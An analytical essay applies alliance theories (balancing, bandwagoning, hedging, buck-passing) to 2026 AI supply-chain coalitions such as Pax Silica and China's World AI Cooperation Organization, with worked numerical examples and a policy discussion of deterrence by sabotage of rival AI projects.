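# How sudden coalition realignments could reshape international AI competition and cooperation

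## Coalitions in AI and what counts as a sudden realignment

Advanced artificial intelligence depends on a supply chain that no single country controls. American firms design the leading chips, a Taiwanese firm makes most of them, a Dutch firm builds the machines that print their circuits, and Chinese refiners process many of the minerals used in the chips. Governments and companies have formed loose groups whose members trade with one another, share technology and try to keep some of it from rivals. A coalition realignment is a change in who supports whom among these actors, and it may take decades or a few months. Fast realignments matter a good deal for AI because the right to buy chips, run data centres or use a foreign model usually depends on whether the supplier's government counts the buyer as a partner.

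Such a change can be hard to recognise while it is happening. On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held the first three-way meeting of American, Chinese and Russian leaders, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi, Putin begin historic meeting with Ukraine war on agenda* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reported that the meeting unnerved smaller countries, which feared that the three might disregard their interests. On the same day, a US rule took effect that made it harder for Chinese companies to use American AI chips. Under the rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide significant computing power to companies with Chinese parents. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, puts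 the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure in US export rules. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small facility by current standards. Together, the two events left it unclear whether Washington was moving towards Beijing or further away.

### Six terms

An alliance, in the strict sense, is a formal treaty in which states promise each other military help or neutrality, though news reports use the word for almost any group of cooperating states. The usual example is the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, whose members agree to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Alignment is broader and needs no document. It is a state's or firm's expectation that some actors will support it and others will oppose it. Taiwan has had no defence treaty with the United States since 1980, but its government still expects and receives American weapons and political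 backing.

A coalition is a group of states or firms acting together for a stated purpose, and it may be temporary. Egypt and Syria fought alongside the United States in 1991 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and the coalition broke up soon afterwards. A bloc lasts longer, and its members cooperate on many issues and limit their dealings with a rival group, as the Soviet Union and its East European partners did for four decades.

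The last two terms describe change. A rapprochement reduces hostility between rivals and leaves their alliances in place. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, neither gave up an ally. A realignment is a change in who supports whom on a central question. Egypt realigned in the 1970s. President Anwar Sadat expelled his Soviet military advisers in 1972, and by 1979 he had signed an American-brokered peace treaty with Israel and made the United States his main backer.

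### A test for sudden realignment

A sudden realignment has to meet three conditions:

1. An actor's main partner or main opponent changes. Warmer or cooler relations with the same partner are not enough.
2. The change covers a central issue, meaning one on which the actor's security or its access to advanced AI depends.
3. The change happens faster than partners can adjust, for instance by finding another supplier or rewriting their plans.

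How sudden a realignment is depends on how long the partners need to replace what they lose. A company can move its office software to another vendor in weeks, but a large data centre takes a year or more to build and a chip factory takes several. Six months' notice may therefore be ample for replacing software but far too little for replacing a data centre or chip factory. Egypt's turn clearly meets the conditions on partner and issue, but its speed is doubtful. The expulsion of the advisers was abrupt, but Moscow had most of a decade to build up other partnerships in the region.

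The Shenzhen meeting does not come close to a sudden realignment in AI. *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines* (DeCamp, 2026) summarises the joint statement as covering nuclear risk, reform of the United Nations, the supply of refined petroleum and limits on international courts, and does not mention AI. The United States and China remained each other's main opponent in AI, as the new chip rule confirmed. The summit was at most a step towards rapprochement, and may turn out to be less.

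Singapore is a harder case. The same rule imposed licence requirements on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because US officials feared that traders there were diverting chips to China. Yet Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that on 15 November Singapore also joined the United States and eight others in a declaration on protecting sensitive technology, four days before the chip rule came into force. The rule came quickly and touched a central issue, but the United States remained Singapore's main supplier of AI chips, and the rule exempts sales to qualifying customers with American parent companies. The terms of the partnership changed suddenly, but Singapore did not change partners. It would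 become a realignment if Singapore turned to China for most of its chips, or if Washington began to treat the city as a rival's outpost.

Deciding which country is a state's "main partner" takes some judgement, since a state can rely on one country for protection and another for trade. It makes sense to judge this one issue at a time and to name the issue.

### Who holds what

Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is the most unequally distributed of the inputs. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset, and China about 15%. These figures give only a rough ratio, because the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's machines and is now well over a year old. They also count machines by location rather than by user. A Chinese company can rent American chips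 in a Malaysian data centre, and the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) gave this kind of remote access as its reason for the November rule.

The strongest AI models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a realignment damages relations with the supplier's country, a government can keep using a model it has downloaded, but it can lose access to one on foreign servers if the owner cuts it off.

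Further up the chain, the holdings are scattered among smaller countries:

- The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.
- Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced chips.
- Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.
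- Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, produce about half of the world's silicon wafers, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*.
- China refines around nine-tenths of the world's rare earths. It is also expanding in older types of chip, which made up 88% of chip sales by volume in 2023; the US Congressional Research Service projects that China could have 38% of production by 2030.

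Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes a planned investment fund that would draw money from Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the United Arab Emirates' Mubadala. The Gulf states also have cheap energy, which they hope will attract AI companies.

### Why one scarce input is enough

A state with a single item from that list can bargain with much larger ones, because the inputs are complements: a chip needs all of them, and more of one cannot make up for the lack of another. Economists write this as

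Q = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ)

where Q is the number of finished chips, xᵢ is the available quantity of input i, and aᵢ is the quantity that each chip needs. The scarcest input sets the output. Suppose that a material accounts for $1 of the cost of a $100 product and has one supplier. If the supplier stops selling, it loses $1 of revenue per unit, and the buyer loses a $100 product. The buyer will concede a lot to avoid that, far more than the price of the material would suggest.

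A supplier's power over a buyer lasts only while the buyer has no alternative. Stockpiles, rival suppliers and redesigned products weaken it, and threatening to cut off supply encourages buyers to invest in them. The threat can still work very well in the short run. In October 2025 China announced broad licensing requirements for rare earth exports. Within weeks Trump and Xi agreed a truce in which China suspended those requirements for a year and the United States did the same with a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms.

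The Netherlands shows both the strength and the limits of such a position. It is a middle power in AI, a state with real assets that cannot match the United States or China across the whole field. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, written before the European Union joined the group, argues that Washington was prioritizing bilateral ties with key European countries, beginning with the Netherlands because of ASML. Dutch officials could take part from December 2025 as a "non-signing partner", a status few other countries could have obtained. But ASML's machines contain American components, which gives the US government some control over where they go, and in June 2026 Dutch officials and industry representatives were voicing concern about further restrictions on sales to China.

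### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the American attempt to organise these holdings. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed within about ten weeks. Ten more countries signed in one week of June 2026, including Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records the EU's own signature that month. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, puts the number of signatories at 25 by August. Published totals differ by one or two, mostly because some include the EU and the Netherlands and others don't. The figure of 25 matches the number of states that had signed by then, most recently Italy, and excludes the EU.

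Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, called it an "economic security coalition" in remarks that the Hudson Institute published. "Coalition" is accurate, because the *Pax Silica Declaration* sets out shared aims without imposing binding duties on its signatories. They want to reduce excessive dependence on unreliable suppliers, which in practice means China, though the text does not name it. They "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology, and they see a need to cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. The text has no penalties, dispute procedure or withdrawal clause.

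Two later documents go somewhat further. In a separate statement on AI opportunity, 35 countries commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to the summary in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, which Singapore signed, sets up five working groups and shared definitions of the technologies and infrastructure that need protection. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes it as political cooperation that leaves specific measures to each government. Only ten of the members signed it, which suggests an inner circle may be forming.

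Members can expect projects in return, but these have been modest so far. Helberg told IANS (*AI security*, 2026) of $50 million in aid for an AI logistics platform in Panama, a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University and an industrial zone in the Philippines. Bean supports the initiative but concedes that it has few tangible results and warns that it will lose relevance without them. He describes a hub-and-spoke structure in which each partner deals mainly with Washington. This lets the United States ask each country for what it does best, but it leaves the partners with few ties to one another. The terms can also be contentious. A Philippine official said in May 2026 that the United States had asked for American law to apply in the industrial zone and Manila had refused. Helberg denied seeking diplomatic immunity for US personnel and said the aim was legal certainty for investors.

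### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's counterpart to Pax Silica is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It came into being a year later with 29 founding members. China offered Shanghai as its seat. The Chinese government proposed the body to promote cooperation on innovation, narrow the gaps between countries in access to AI, and coordinate rules. China is thus asking governments to work together on AI development and governance, whereas Pax Silica is a call to choose reliable suppliers and guard technology. China's offer is likely to appeal most to countries that hold none of the scarce inputs and so have little to contribute to a supply-chain coalition.

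Singapore and Kazakhstan belong to both groupings. Kazakhstan is also a formal ally of Russia through the Collective Security Treaty Organization. When it signed the Pax Silica declaration, it gained a partner on minerals and technology without losing any existing partners, so this was not a realignment. Overlaps like these are the main reason to call the two groupings coalitions rather than blocs. Members of a bloc limit their dealings with the other side. Neither grouping requires this for entry, although some governments already feel pressure to choose between them.

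### Why most AI alignments are easy to leave

Neither grouping is an alliance, because membership does not include a promise to defend other members. Some members, including Japan and South Korea, have defense treaties with the United States, but those treaties concern armed attack and do not give any country a right to chips.

The legal difference is clearest when a member wants to leave. A NATO member must give a year's notice, which gives the others time to react and its own government time to reconsider, whereas a signatory of Pax Silica can stop cooperating at any time without breaking any obligation. Joining is just as easy. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticises how the EU joined, with the member states' ambassadors authorising the signature in early June without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment. Few politicians have risked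 anything on a commitment of that kind, so few would suffer politically for dropping it.

Treaties can break, as when Italy abandoned the Triple Alliance in 1915 and went to war against its former ally Austria-Hungary. Informal ties, meanwhile, may hold for practical reasons. A country that has filled its data centres with American chips, trained its engineers on American software and signed long contracts for power cannot replace all of that within a few months, whatever its foreign ministry decides. Leaving a joint declaration would do it almost no harm, but losing American supplies could set it back years.

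The United States, as the supplier, is in a much easier position. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the system, and rescinded most of it in the rule of November 2026, which added the licences for Singapore and the four other countries. The terms of access for America's partners thus changed three times in 22 months, and no treaty gave them a say. The November rule applied to new shipments four days after BIS announced it, while data centres already providing significant compute to Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a licence.

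## Balancing: how states choose whom to oppose

A government that buys its chips and AI models abroad is vulnerable to its supplier, yet most such governments regard the supplier as a friend. The political scientist Stephen Walt developed the best-known explanation in a 1985 article and a book, *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argued that states respond to threats, and that the strongest state is not always the most threatening. A threatened state can balance, by building its own strength or joining others against the threatening power, or it can bandwagon, by joining the stronger side. Walt expected most states to balance most of the time.

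### Power and threat

Walt was revising balance-of-power theory, which Kenneth Waltz set out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz reasoned that no world government protects states from one another, so each has to see to its own survival. A state that grows much stronger than the rest could one day conquer them, whatever its leaders intend today. States that are free to choose should therefore side with the weaker of two great powers.

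Walt kept much of this reasoning but replaced power with threat, which he traced to four sources:

- Total power: a state's population, industry, wealth and armed forces.
- Nearness: neighbours are more worrying than distant states, because armies lose strength over distance.
- Offensive capability: the means to threaten another state's territory or sovereignty at an acceptable cost.
- Perceived intentions: whether others believe that the state wants to take territory or control who governs elsewhere.

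He gave no formula for adding these up, and thought that nobody could know in advance which would weigh most in a given case.

The two theories predict different alliances for the early Cold War. In 1950 the American economy was almost three times the size of the Soviet one, so by Waltz's rule Western Europe and Japan should have sided with Moscow. They sided with Washington instead. Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, explains their choice by the three sources of threat other than overall power. The Soviet Union was next door to many medium-sized powers, had a large army suited to conquest, and had leaders who openly wanted to spread communism. The United States was an ocean away from both regions and had no territorial ambitions there.

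Waltz's defenders can answer that he never meant to predict such choices. As Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder explain in *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, his theory concerns properties of the international system, such as the recurrence of war and of balances of power. Two opposing camps did form after 1945, as he would expect. But a theory limited to such properties cannot predict which camp Japan will join, and for AI coalitions that is more useful to know.

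### The four sources in AI

Total power is the easiest to apply to AI, where it means compute, models, researchers, money and electricity. A state's total power looks much the same to every government. Offensive capability is the part of this power that a government can use against others, for example when its models break into computer networks, guide weapons or analyse intelligence. The two are harder to separate in AI than they were for steel and tanks, because the same model can write office software and search for flaws in a rival's power grid.

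Governments judge each other's intentions from behaviour such as espionage, cyberattacks and territorial claims. A supplier's treatment of its other customers also matters to a country that buys AI from abroad.

*China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior* (Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira, 2024) concludes that proximity no longer matters for emerging technologies, since a cyberattack can come from anywhere. That seems too strong, because physical distance still matters for chips. The strait between China and Taiwan's chip factories is only about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Distance also mattered to Walt because it limited how much harm one state could do to another. In AI, that limit depends largely on how much a country relies on another's models, clouds and chips. Some of the evidence the paper discusses under geography, such as the AI surveillance technology that Chinese companies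 supply to 63 countries, is evidence about dependence.

One can make this kind of exposure more exact. For a country that buys several services from one foreign state, a rough measure is

E = Σ vᵢ · sᵢ · max(0, rᵢ − nᵢ)

where vᵢ is the daily cost of losing service i, sᵢ is the share of it that comes from the foreign state, rᵢ is the number of days needed to replace it, and nᵢ is the number of days of notice. Suppose that a hospital network runs entirely on a foreign cloud, would lose $2 million a day without it, needs 120 days to move and gets 30 days' notice. Its exposure is 2 × 1 × 90, or $180 million. A tested backup that takes over within 30 days reduces the figure to zero, even if the hospitals go on using the foreign cloud every day.

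Unlike nearness, dependence can be one-sided. Canadian hospitals can depend on American cloud services without any American hospital depending on Canadian ones. A country can also reduce its dependence, but it cannot move away from a neighbour. The most awkward difference for Walt's theory is that dependence makes a supplier both more dangerous and harder to oppose, so a state may recognise a threat and do nothing about it for years.

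### Western balancing against China

Papageorgiou and her co-authors asked whether Western states have balanced against China in emerging technologies, including AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. They called their study a plausibility probe, a preliminary check on whether a theory deserves a full test. With data from 2017 to 2023, they estimated the threat from China by measures such as market shares, patents and spending. They then looked for three responses, which they ranked from mildest to strongest: diplomatic coordination, bans and export controls, and lasting partnerships that exclude China.

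China had become more threatening by most of their measures. It rose from 35th to 11th in the Global Innovation Index between 2013 and 2022. In 2020 it had 15% of the world's chip manufacturing capacity, against 10% for the United States, though it still relied on foreign equipment. They assessed offensive capability by examining "military–civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. Their evidence on intentions was mainly reports of espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation.

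The United States and the EU began coordinating on export controls through a Trade and Technology Council in 2021. Britain ordered its operators to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from 5G networks by 2027, and in January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. One paper counted the Quad, which links the United States, India, Japan and Australia, among the stronger partnerships and concluded that Western states were balancing gradually against China.

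This evidence fits Walt's theory, but it fits bandwagoning nearly as well. The study treated acceptance of American recommendations as balancing against China, although it also describes how hard Washington pressed its allies over Huawei and how some agreements took months of arduous negotiation. An ally that gives in to the strongest state is closer to bandwagoning than to balancing.

India, which is not a treaty ally of the United States, is probably the best evidence for Walt. It banned the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat in 2020, soon after a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers on their shared border. That case also suggests that geography should have stayed in the theory. Another limit is that much of the paper's evidence on China's intentions comes from American officials and think tanks. The paper also covers only responses to China, so it could not have detected balancing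 against the United States.

### Are America's friends starting to balance?

Walt thinks that balancing against the United States may have begun. The United States had no equal after the Cold War, but at first only a few weak and hostile states openly worked against it. Walt says its allies stayed because institutions such as NATO already existed, the future was uncertain, American protection was a good deal, and the United States directed its worst impulses at other countries. European governments that disliked the 2003 invasion of Iraq went no further than "soft balancing", which meant resisting without changing sides. Walt expected this restraint to last unless the United States began a major effort to expand.

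Walt thinks Donald Trump's second term has met that condition. Trump has claimed Greenland, spoken of absorbing Canada, used tariffs to extract concessions and threatened force against Denmark, a NATO ally. America's total power and its distance from Europe have hardly changed, so Walt identifies its intentions as the new factor. As evidence that other states are responding, he cites a firmer tone among European leaders and Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's trip to Beijing in January 2026 to announce a "new strategic partnership". Walt returned to the subject that spring in his *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Predatory Hegemon*.

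The evidence from AI is less favourable to Walt. Germany and the European Union joined Pax Silica five months after his column appeared. Membership is easy to drop, so joining shows little loyalty to Washington, but a visit to Beijing also takes little commitment and is weak evidence of balancing. Walt says that allies have been slow to push back because cutting ties with Washington would hurt them and few want to go first. So far, "distancing" describes their conduct better than "balancing". Stronger evidence of balancing would be a government moving essential services off American clouds at substantial expense, or joining others in refusing American export rules.

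### An illustration: the view from Canada and Japan

The table below applies Walt's theory to Canada and Japan in 2026 and adds dependence as a fifth source of threat. The ratings are rough judgements for illustration.

| Source of threat | United States, seen from Canada | China, seen from Canada | United States, seen from Japan | China, seen from Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total power in AI | High | Medium | High | Medium |
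| Nearness | High | Low | Low | High |
| Dependence | High (clouds, models, chips) | Low | High (clouds, models, chips) | Medium (rare earths) |
| Offensive capability | High | Medium | High | High |
| Hostile intentions | Medium | Medium | Low | High |

For Canada, the United States already rates high on every factor except intentions, so Canada's judgment of American intentions matters most. If Washington dropped its talk of annexation, Canada would probably go back to treating its dependence on the United States as a business matter. If Washington threatened to cut off chips or cloud services to win a territorial concession, the theory would predict open opposition. Canada's rating of China matters much less, because Canada might buy more from China but would have little reason to rely on it for protection.

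Japan's position depends on China. The two countries dispute the Senkaku Islands, and Chinese coast guard ships regularly patrol the waters around them. Walt argued in an earlier article, which he discussed on the International Security Podcast, that some theorists exaggerate China's incentives to dominate East Asia. In May 2026, in *Chinese Hegemony Might Be Happening*, he treated Chinese dominance as a real possibility. If Japan's fear of China's intentions eased for good, it would lose its main reason for accepting so much dependence on the United States. If Japan came to see American intentions as more threatening, it would face two threats and would probably spend more on its own chips and models.

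The table doesn't cover whether a protector can be relied on. Japan might lose confidence in American help without seeing the United States as hostile. Under Walt's theory, Japan would then balance harder against China, alone or with neighbours such as Australia and South Korea. If Japan were isolated, though, it might seek terms with Beijing, since Walt accepts that weak or isolated states sometimes accommodate a threatening power.

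### Balancing alone and balancing together

Political scientists distinguish internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength, from external balancing, in which it works with others (McCallion 2024, *Grand strategy*, an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities). In AI, internal balancing could mean building national data centres, chip factories or models, but governments also build these for economic reasons. Canada announced C$2 billion for domestic AI computing in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so it would be wrong to read that plan as a response to his threats.

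Few countries can get far alone, because the inputs to an advanced chip come from many countries. China comes closest, with large domestic firms and a long-running programme to replace foreign chip technology. A middle power that wants to depend less on the United States will still need foreign suppliers over which the US government has influence. This favours external balancing. Carney told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that countries between the great powers could compete for favour or "combine to create a third path with impact". Such a coalition would have to include states that still value American protection, so it would probably start with shared data centres or research before risking a dispute over export rules.

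### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state can also hold a rival back by threatening to sabotage its work. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers will do this if a rival comes close to building superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses people in every strategically important field. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike the nuclear doctrine, which deters the use of existing weapons, MAIM would deter a state from finishing a system that nobody has yet seen at work, so leaders would have to base their threats on a forecast.

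Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reduces the argument to three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If China expects this, it will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months.
3. If China attacks, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

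Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the probabilities at about 70%, 60% and 60%. Multiplying them gives about 25%. Raising each estimate by ten points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. He notes that the claims also affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce American response.

The case for the first claim is that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems automate AI research, and Chinese intelligence would probably notice. But even a superintelligent system might fail to disable every Chinese nuclear missile, and a few dozen surviving warheads could be enough to protect China. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might not see the danger in time.

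The second claim draws the most objections. China would fear retaliation, and might prefer to catch up by copying or stealing American models. No obvious line separates ordinary AI development from a project that justifies an attack, so the United States could expand in steps too small to provoke one. Defenders reply that vague threats can still deter. Russian pilots do not know exactly what would lead NATO to shoot them down, but the risk restrains them. China could also make its limits clear through cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage before considering missiles.

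Delaney argues that American voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about AI supremacy, and that China might limit its own AI work in return for American limits. But the United States could instead move its training into underground data centres or spread it over many sites, or it might decide that China was bluffing.

The argument seems strongest for attacks China could deny and weakest for open strikes on American soil. Cyberattacks are already common between rivals, but they are the least likely to set a well-funded project back by six months. Missiles could do more damage, but they would risk nuclear war, and few governments would accept that risk on the basis of a forecast.

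MAIM would change the role of coalitions. A saboteur needs no partners, and Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot compete in AI by other means. Partners that host the leader's data centres could become targets, so they might want security guarantees that current AI agreements do not offer. Under Walt's theory, sabotage could also backfire, because attacking another country's infrastructure is strong evidence of hostile intentions and could unite states that had previously stayed out of the dispute.

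### The historical record

Walt examined 36 alliances formed in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found balancing far more often than bandwagoning. The historian Paul Schroeder challenged this view in a 1994 essay on European politics from 1648 to 1945. He argued that threatened states often hid by staying neutral, tried to settle the whole conflict through a wider agreement, or joined the stronger side, and that balancing was often a last resort. Russia, Austria and Prussia, for example, were each allied with Napoleon for a time.

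All three later joined the coalition that defeated Napoleon, and Walt has written that balancing is neither instantaneous nor automatic. These points are a fair defense of his theory, but they make it a weaker guide to sudden realignments. Russia allied with Napoleon in 1807 and was fighting him in 1812, so someone who correctly expected Russia to end up opposing France could still have been wrong about its policy for five years.

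Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, looked beyond modern Europe, comparing eight international systems spanning more than 2,000 years, and found no general tendency towards balance. This is stronger evidence against Waltz's theory than against Walt's, because states may try to balance and fail. In ancient China, several states formed coalitions against the rising power of Qin, but Qin broke them up by making separate deals with their members. A leading AI power could try something similar by offering chips to members of an opposing coalition one at a time.

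In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) studied five centuries of coalitions and found that states often balanced against Europe's strongest land power but much less often against the world's strongest sea power. As global power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory.

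Most of this is consistent with Walt's theory, since a distant trading power is less threatening in both its location and its intentions. The finding may also help explain AI coalitions. When American companies sell chips and cloud services around the world, the United States resembles a sea power, and most states have reason to join it. Its claims on Greenland and Canada are more typical of a land power. If Levy and Thompson are right, territorial demands should drive away more partners than a growing American lead in AI would.

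The political scientist John Vasquez made a more basic objection in 1997, arguing that realists, the school to which Waltz and Walt belong, had kept revising their theory to absorb contrary evidence. If a state fails to balance, one can always say that it did not feel threatened. Papageorgiou and her co-authors concede that aggressive intentions are the least developed part of Walt's theory and the hardest to measure. Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four books on the subject, wrote in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* that the evidence contradicts the strong versions of the older balance-of-power theory, and that the weak version is hard to tell apart from its competitors.

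The best way to avoid circular reasoning about threats is to rate them before looking at how states respond. Walt, for example, earlier predicted that allies would not balance seriously against the United States unless it tried to expand, and the next few years will test that prediction.

### Leaving the cost to others

States that agree on a threat may still fail to act, because each would like the others to pay. Suppose four countries could escape their dependence on a foreign supplier by building shared data centres for $12 billion, and each would gain $5 billion from the result. If they split the bill equally, each pays $3 billion and comes out $2 billion ahead. If one drops out but still benefits, it gains the full $5 billion, while the other three pay $4 billion each and come out $1 billion ahead. Each country would therefore do best as the only one to drop out. But if two drop out,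 the other two would have to pay $6 billion each for a gain of $5 billion, and the project collapses.

Members can partly solve this problem by letting only countries that pay use the data centres. The costs of export controls are harder to share fairly. When the Netherlands stops selling chipmaking machines to China, ASML loses the sales, but the benefit goes to every country that fears Chinese AI.

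Christensen and Snyder call this behaviour buck-passing, and argue that it depends on whether leaders think attackers or defenders have the advantage in war. In the 1930s many European leaders thought defenders did, so Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that someone else would stop Germany. Before 1914 leaders thought attackers did, so they feared that losing an ally would be fatal and followed their allies into war. If the argument holds for AI, beliefs about the size of a first mover's advantage will shape coalitions. Governments that expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest have reason to bind themselves to partners early, even reckless ones, while those that expect followers to catch up within months can wait and leave the balancing to others.

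## Bandwagoning and hedging: when states join the leader or avoid choosing

A government that doubts whether others will help it oppose the leading AI power may bandwagon, or side with that power, instead. Walt thinks states do this mainly out of fear, while the political scientist Randall Schweller thinks they do it mainly in the hope of gain. A government can also avoid choosing by hedging, which means keeping useful ties with rival sides so that it depends on neither.

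### Fear and profit

Waltz used "bandwagoning" to mean joining the stronger coalition. Walt narrowed it to joining the side that poses the danger. In his account, the weaker state accepts a subordinate role, concedes more than it receives and tolerates its partner's abuses. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that this describes surrender. In ordinary speech, people jump on a bandwagon because it seems to be winning, usually without being forced.

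Schweller argues that states balance to protect what they have and bandwagon to get something they want, so a state can bandwagon without feeling threatened. Louis XIV of France, for example, bought support for his 1672 war against the Dutch. He promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and territory around the Scheldt estuary, and he won over several German princes with subsidies.

Schweller argues that Walt found little bandwagoning because he looked only at states facing a serious outside threat. Walt had listed a share of the spoils as one motive for bandwagoning, but his choice of cases left out most states that act on it. That criticism is fair, but it does not show how common bandwagoning for profit is. Walt did test whether aid wins allies, and found that American and Soviet aid to the Middle East had little effect by itself on whom states sided with. Vernon Press, describing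 a recent book on the neighbours of China and Russia, reports that bandwagoning has been rare there too. Both findings concern states close to a threat, so they are weak evidence about a distant country that simply wants chips.

The United Arab Emirates has money and energy, needs foreign chips, and has no reason to fear an American attack. Its decision to build its AI sector around American technology fits Schweller's definition of bandwagoning, because it joined the likely winner in return for data centres and access to models. The decision falls outside Walt's definition, which covers only states that give in to a danger.

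The two accounts also differ on what would end such a partnership. A frightened partner leaves when it finds protection elsewhere, while a profit-seeking partner leaves when the rewards stop, or when the rival offers more or looks likely to win. A tariff threat might therefore bring a frightened government into line while giving a profit-seeking one a reason to look for a better offer. Schweller thinks promises work better than threats, since a state that joins under duress will desert at the first opportunity.

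### Powell's three choices

*In the Shadow of Power* (1999), by the political scientist Robert Powell, uses game theory to model the same decision. Powell begins with three ways a state can respond to a threat: move its own resources into defence, bargain with the threatening state, or draw on the strength of allies. In his model of alignment, one state may attack another while a third looks on. The third can balance by helping the target, bandwagon by helping the attacker, or wait.

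A state that joins the stronger side is more likely to win, but it then has to share the gains with a powerful partner. Joining the weaker side leaves it in a better position if that side wins, but victory is less likely. Waiting avoids the losses of fighting, but the state may later face the victor alone.

A much simplified version shows what determines the third state's choice. The attacker has a strength of 5, the target 3 and the third state 2. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, and the winners divide gains worth 100 in proportion to their strength.

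- If the third state joins the attacker, their side has a 70% chance of winning, and the third state would get two-sevenths of the gains. Its expected return is 20.
- If it joins the target, their side has a 50% chance, and it would get two-fifths. Its expected return is again 20.

The tie breaks if forces are more effective together than apart. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its combined strength, for example, the attacker's side wins about 84% of the time. Joining the attacker then returns about 24, while joining the target still returns 20.

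Powell did not find that states generally balance. States in his model tend to bandwagon when combining forces makes them much stronger, and to wait when it adds little, since a partner's help is then hardly enough to justify fighting. Balancing makes most sense when help could save the target and the attacker would be a dangerous neighbour afterwards.

A middle power's case for joining the AI leader depends on whether its electricity, money or engineers would add more to the leader's projects than to a smaller group's. If only the leader can reach the scale that useful models need, contributions to a smaller group are largely wasted and the state does better by joining the leader. It loses little by waiting if cheaper models can handle most tasks.

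### When hedging stops paying

A state that hedges, unlike one that waits, gives something up now so that it can still turn to either side. It pays for two sets of suppliers, or receives less than a fully committed partner would.

Suppose that a middle power gets 10 if it commits to the side that ends up leading, 2 if it commits to a side that does not, and 6 if it hedges. Let p be the chance that a given side ends up leading, and h the value of hedging. Committing to that side is better when

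10p + 2(1 − p) > h, or p > (h − 2)/(10 − 2)

If hedging is worth 6 (h = 6), the state commits to a side once it thinks that side has more than a 50% chance of winning. If the leading powers demand exclusivity and the value of hedging falls to 4, the threshold drops to 25%.

The example works only if there is some chance that neither side will lead for long. If one side had to win, the favourite would have at least a 50% chance, and hedging, worth 6, could never beat backing it. Suppose instead that a government gives the United States a 45% chance of lasting leadership, China 20%, and neither 35%. Committing to the United States is worth 5.6, less than the 6 from hedging, so the government hedges. If exclusivity rules cut the value of hedging to 4, it commits, although it has not changed its mind about who will win.

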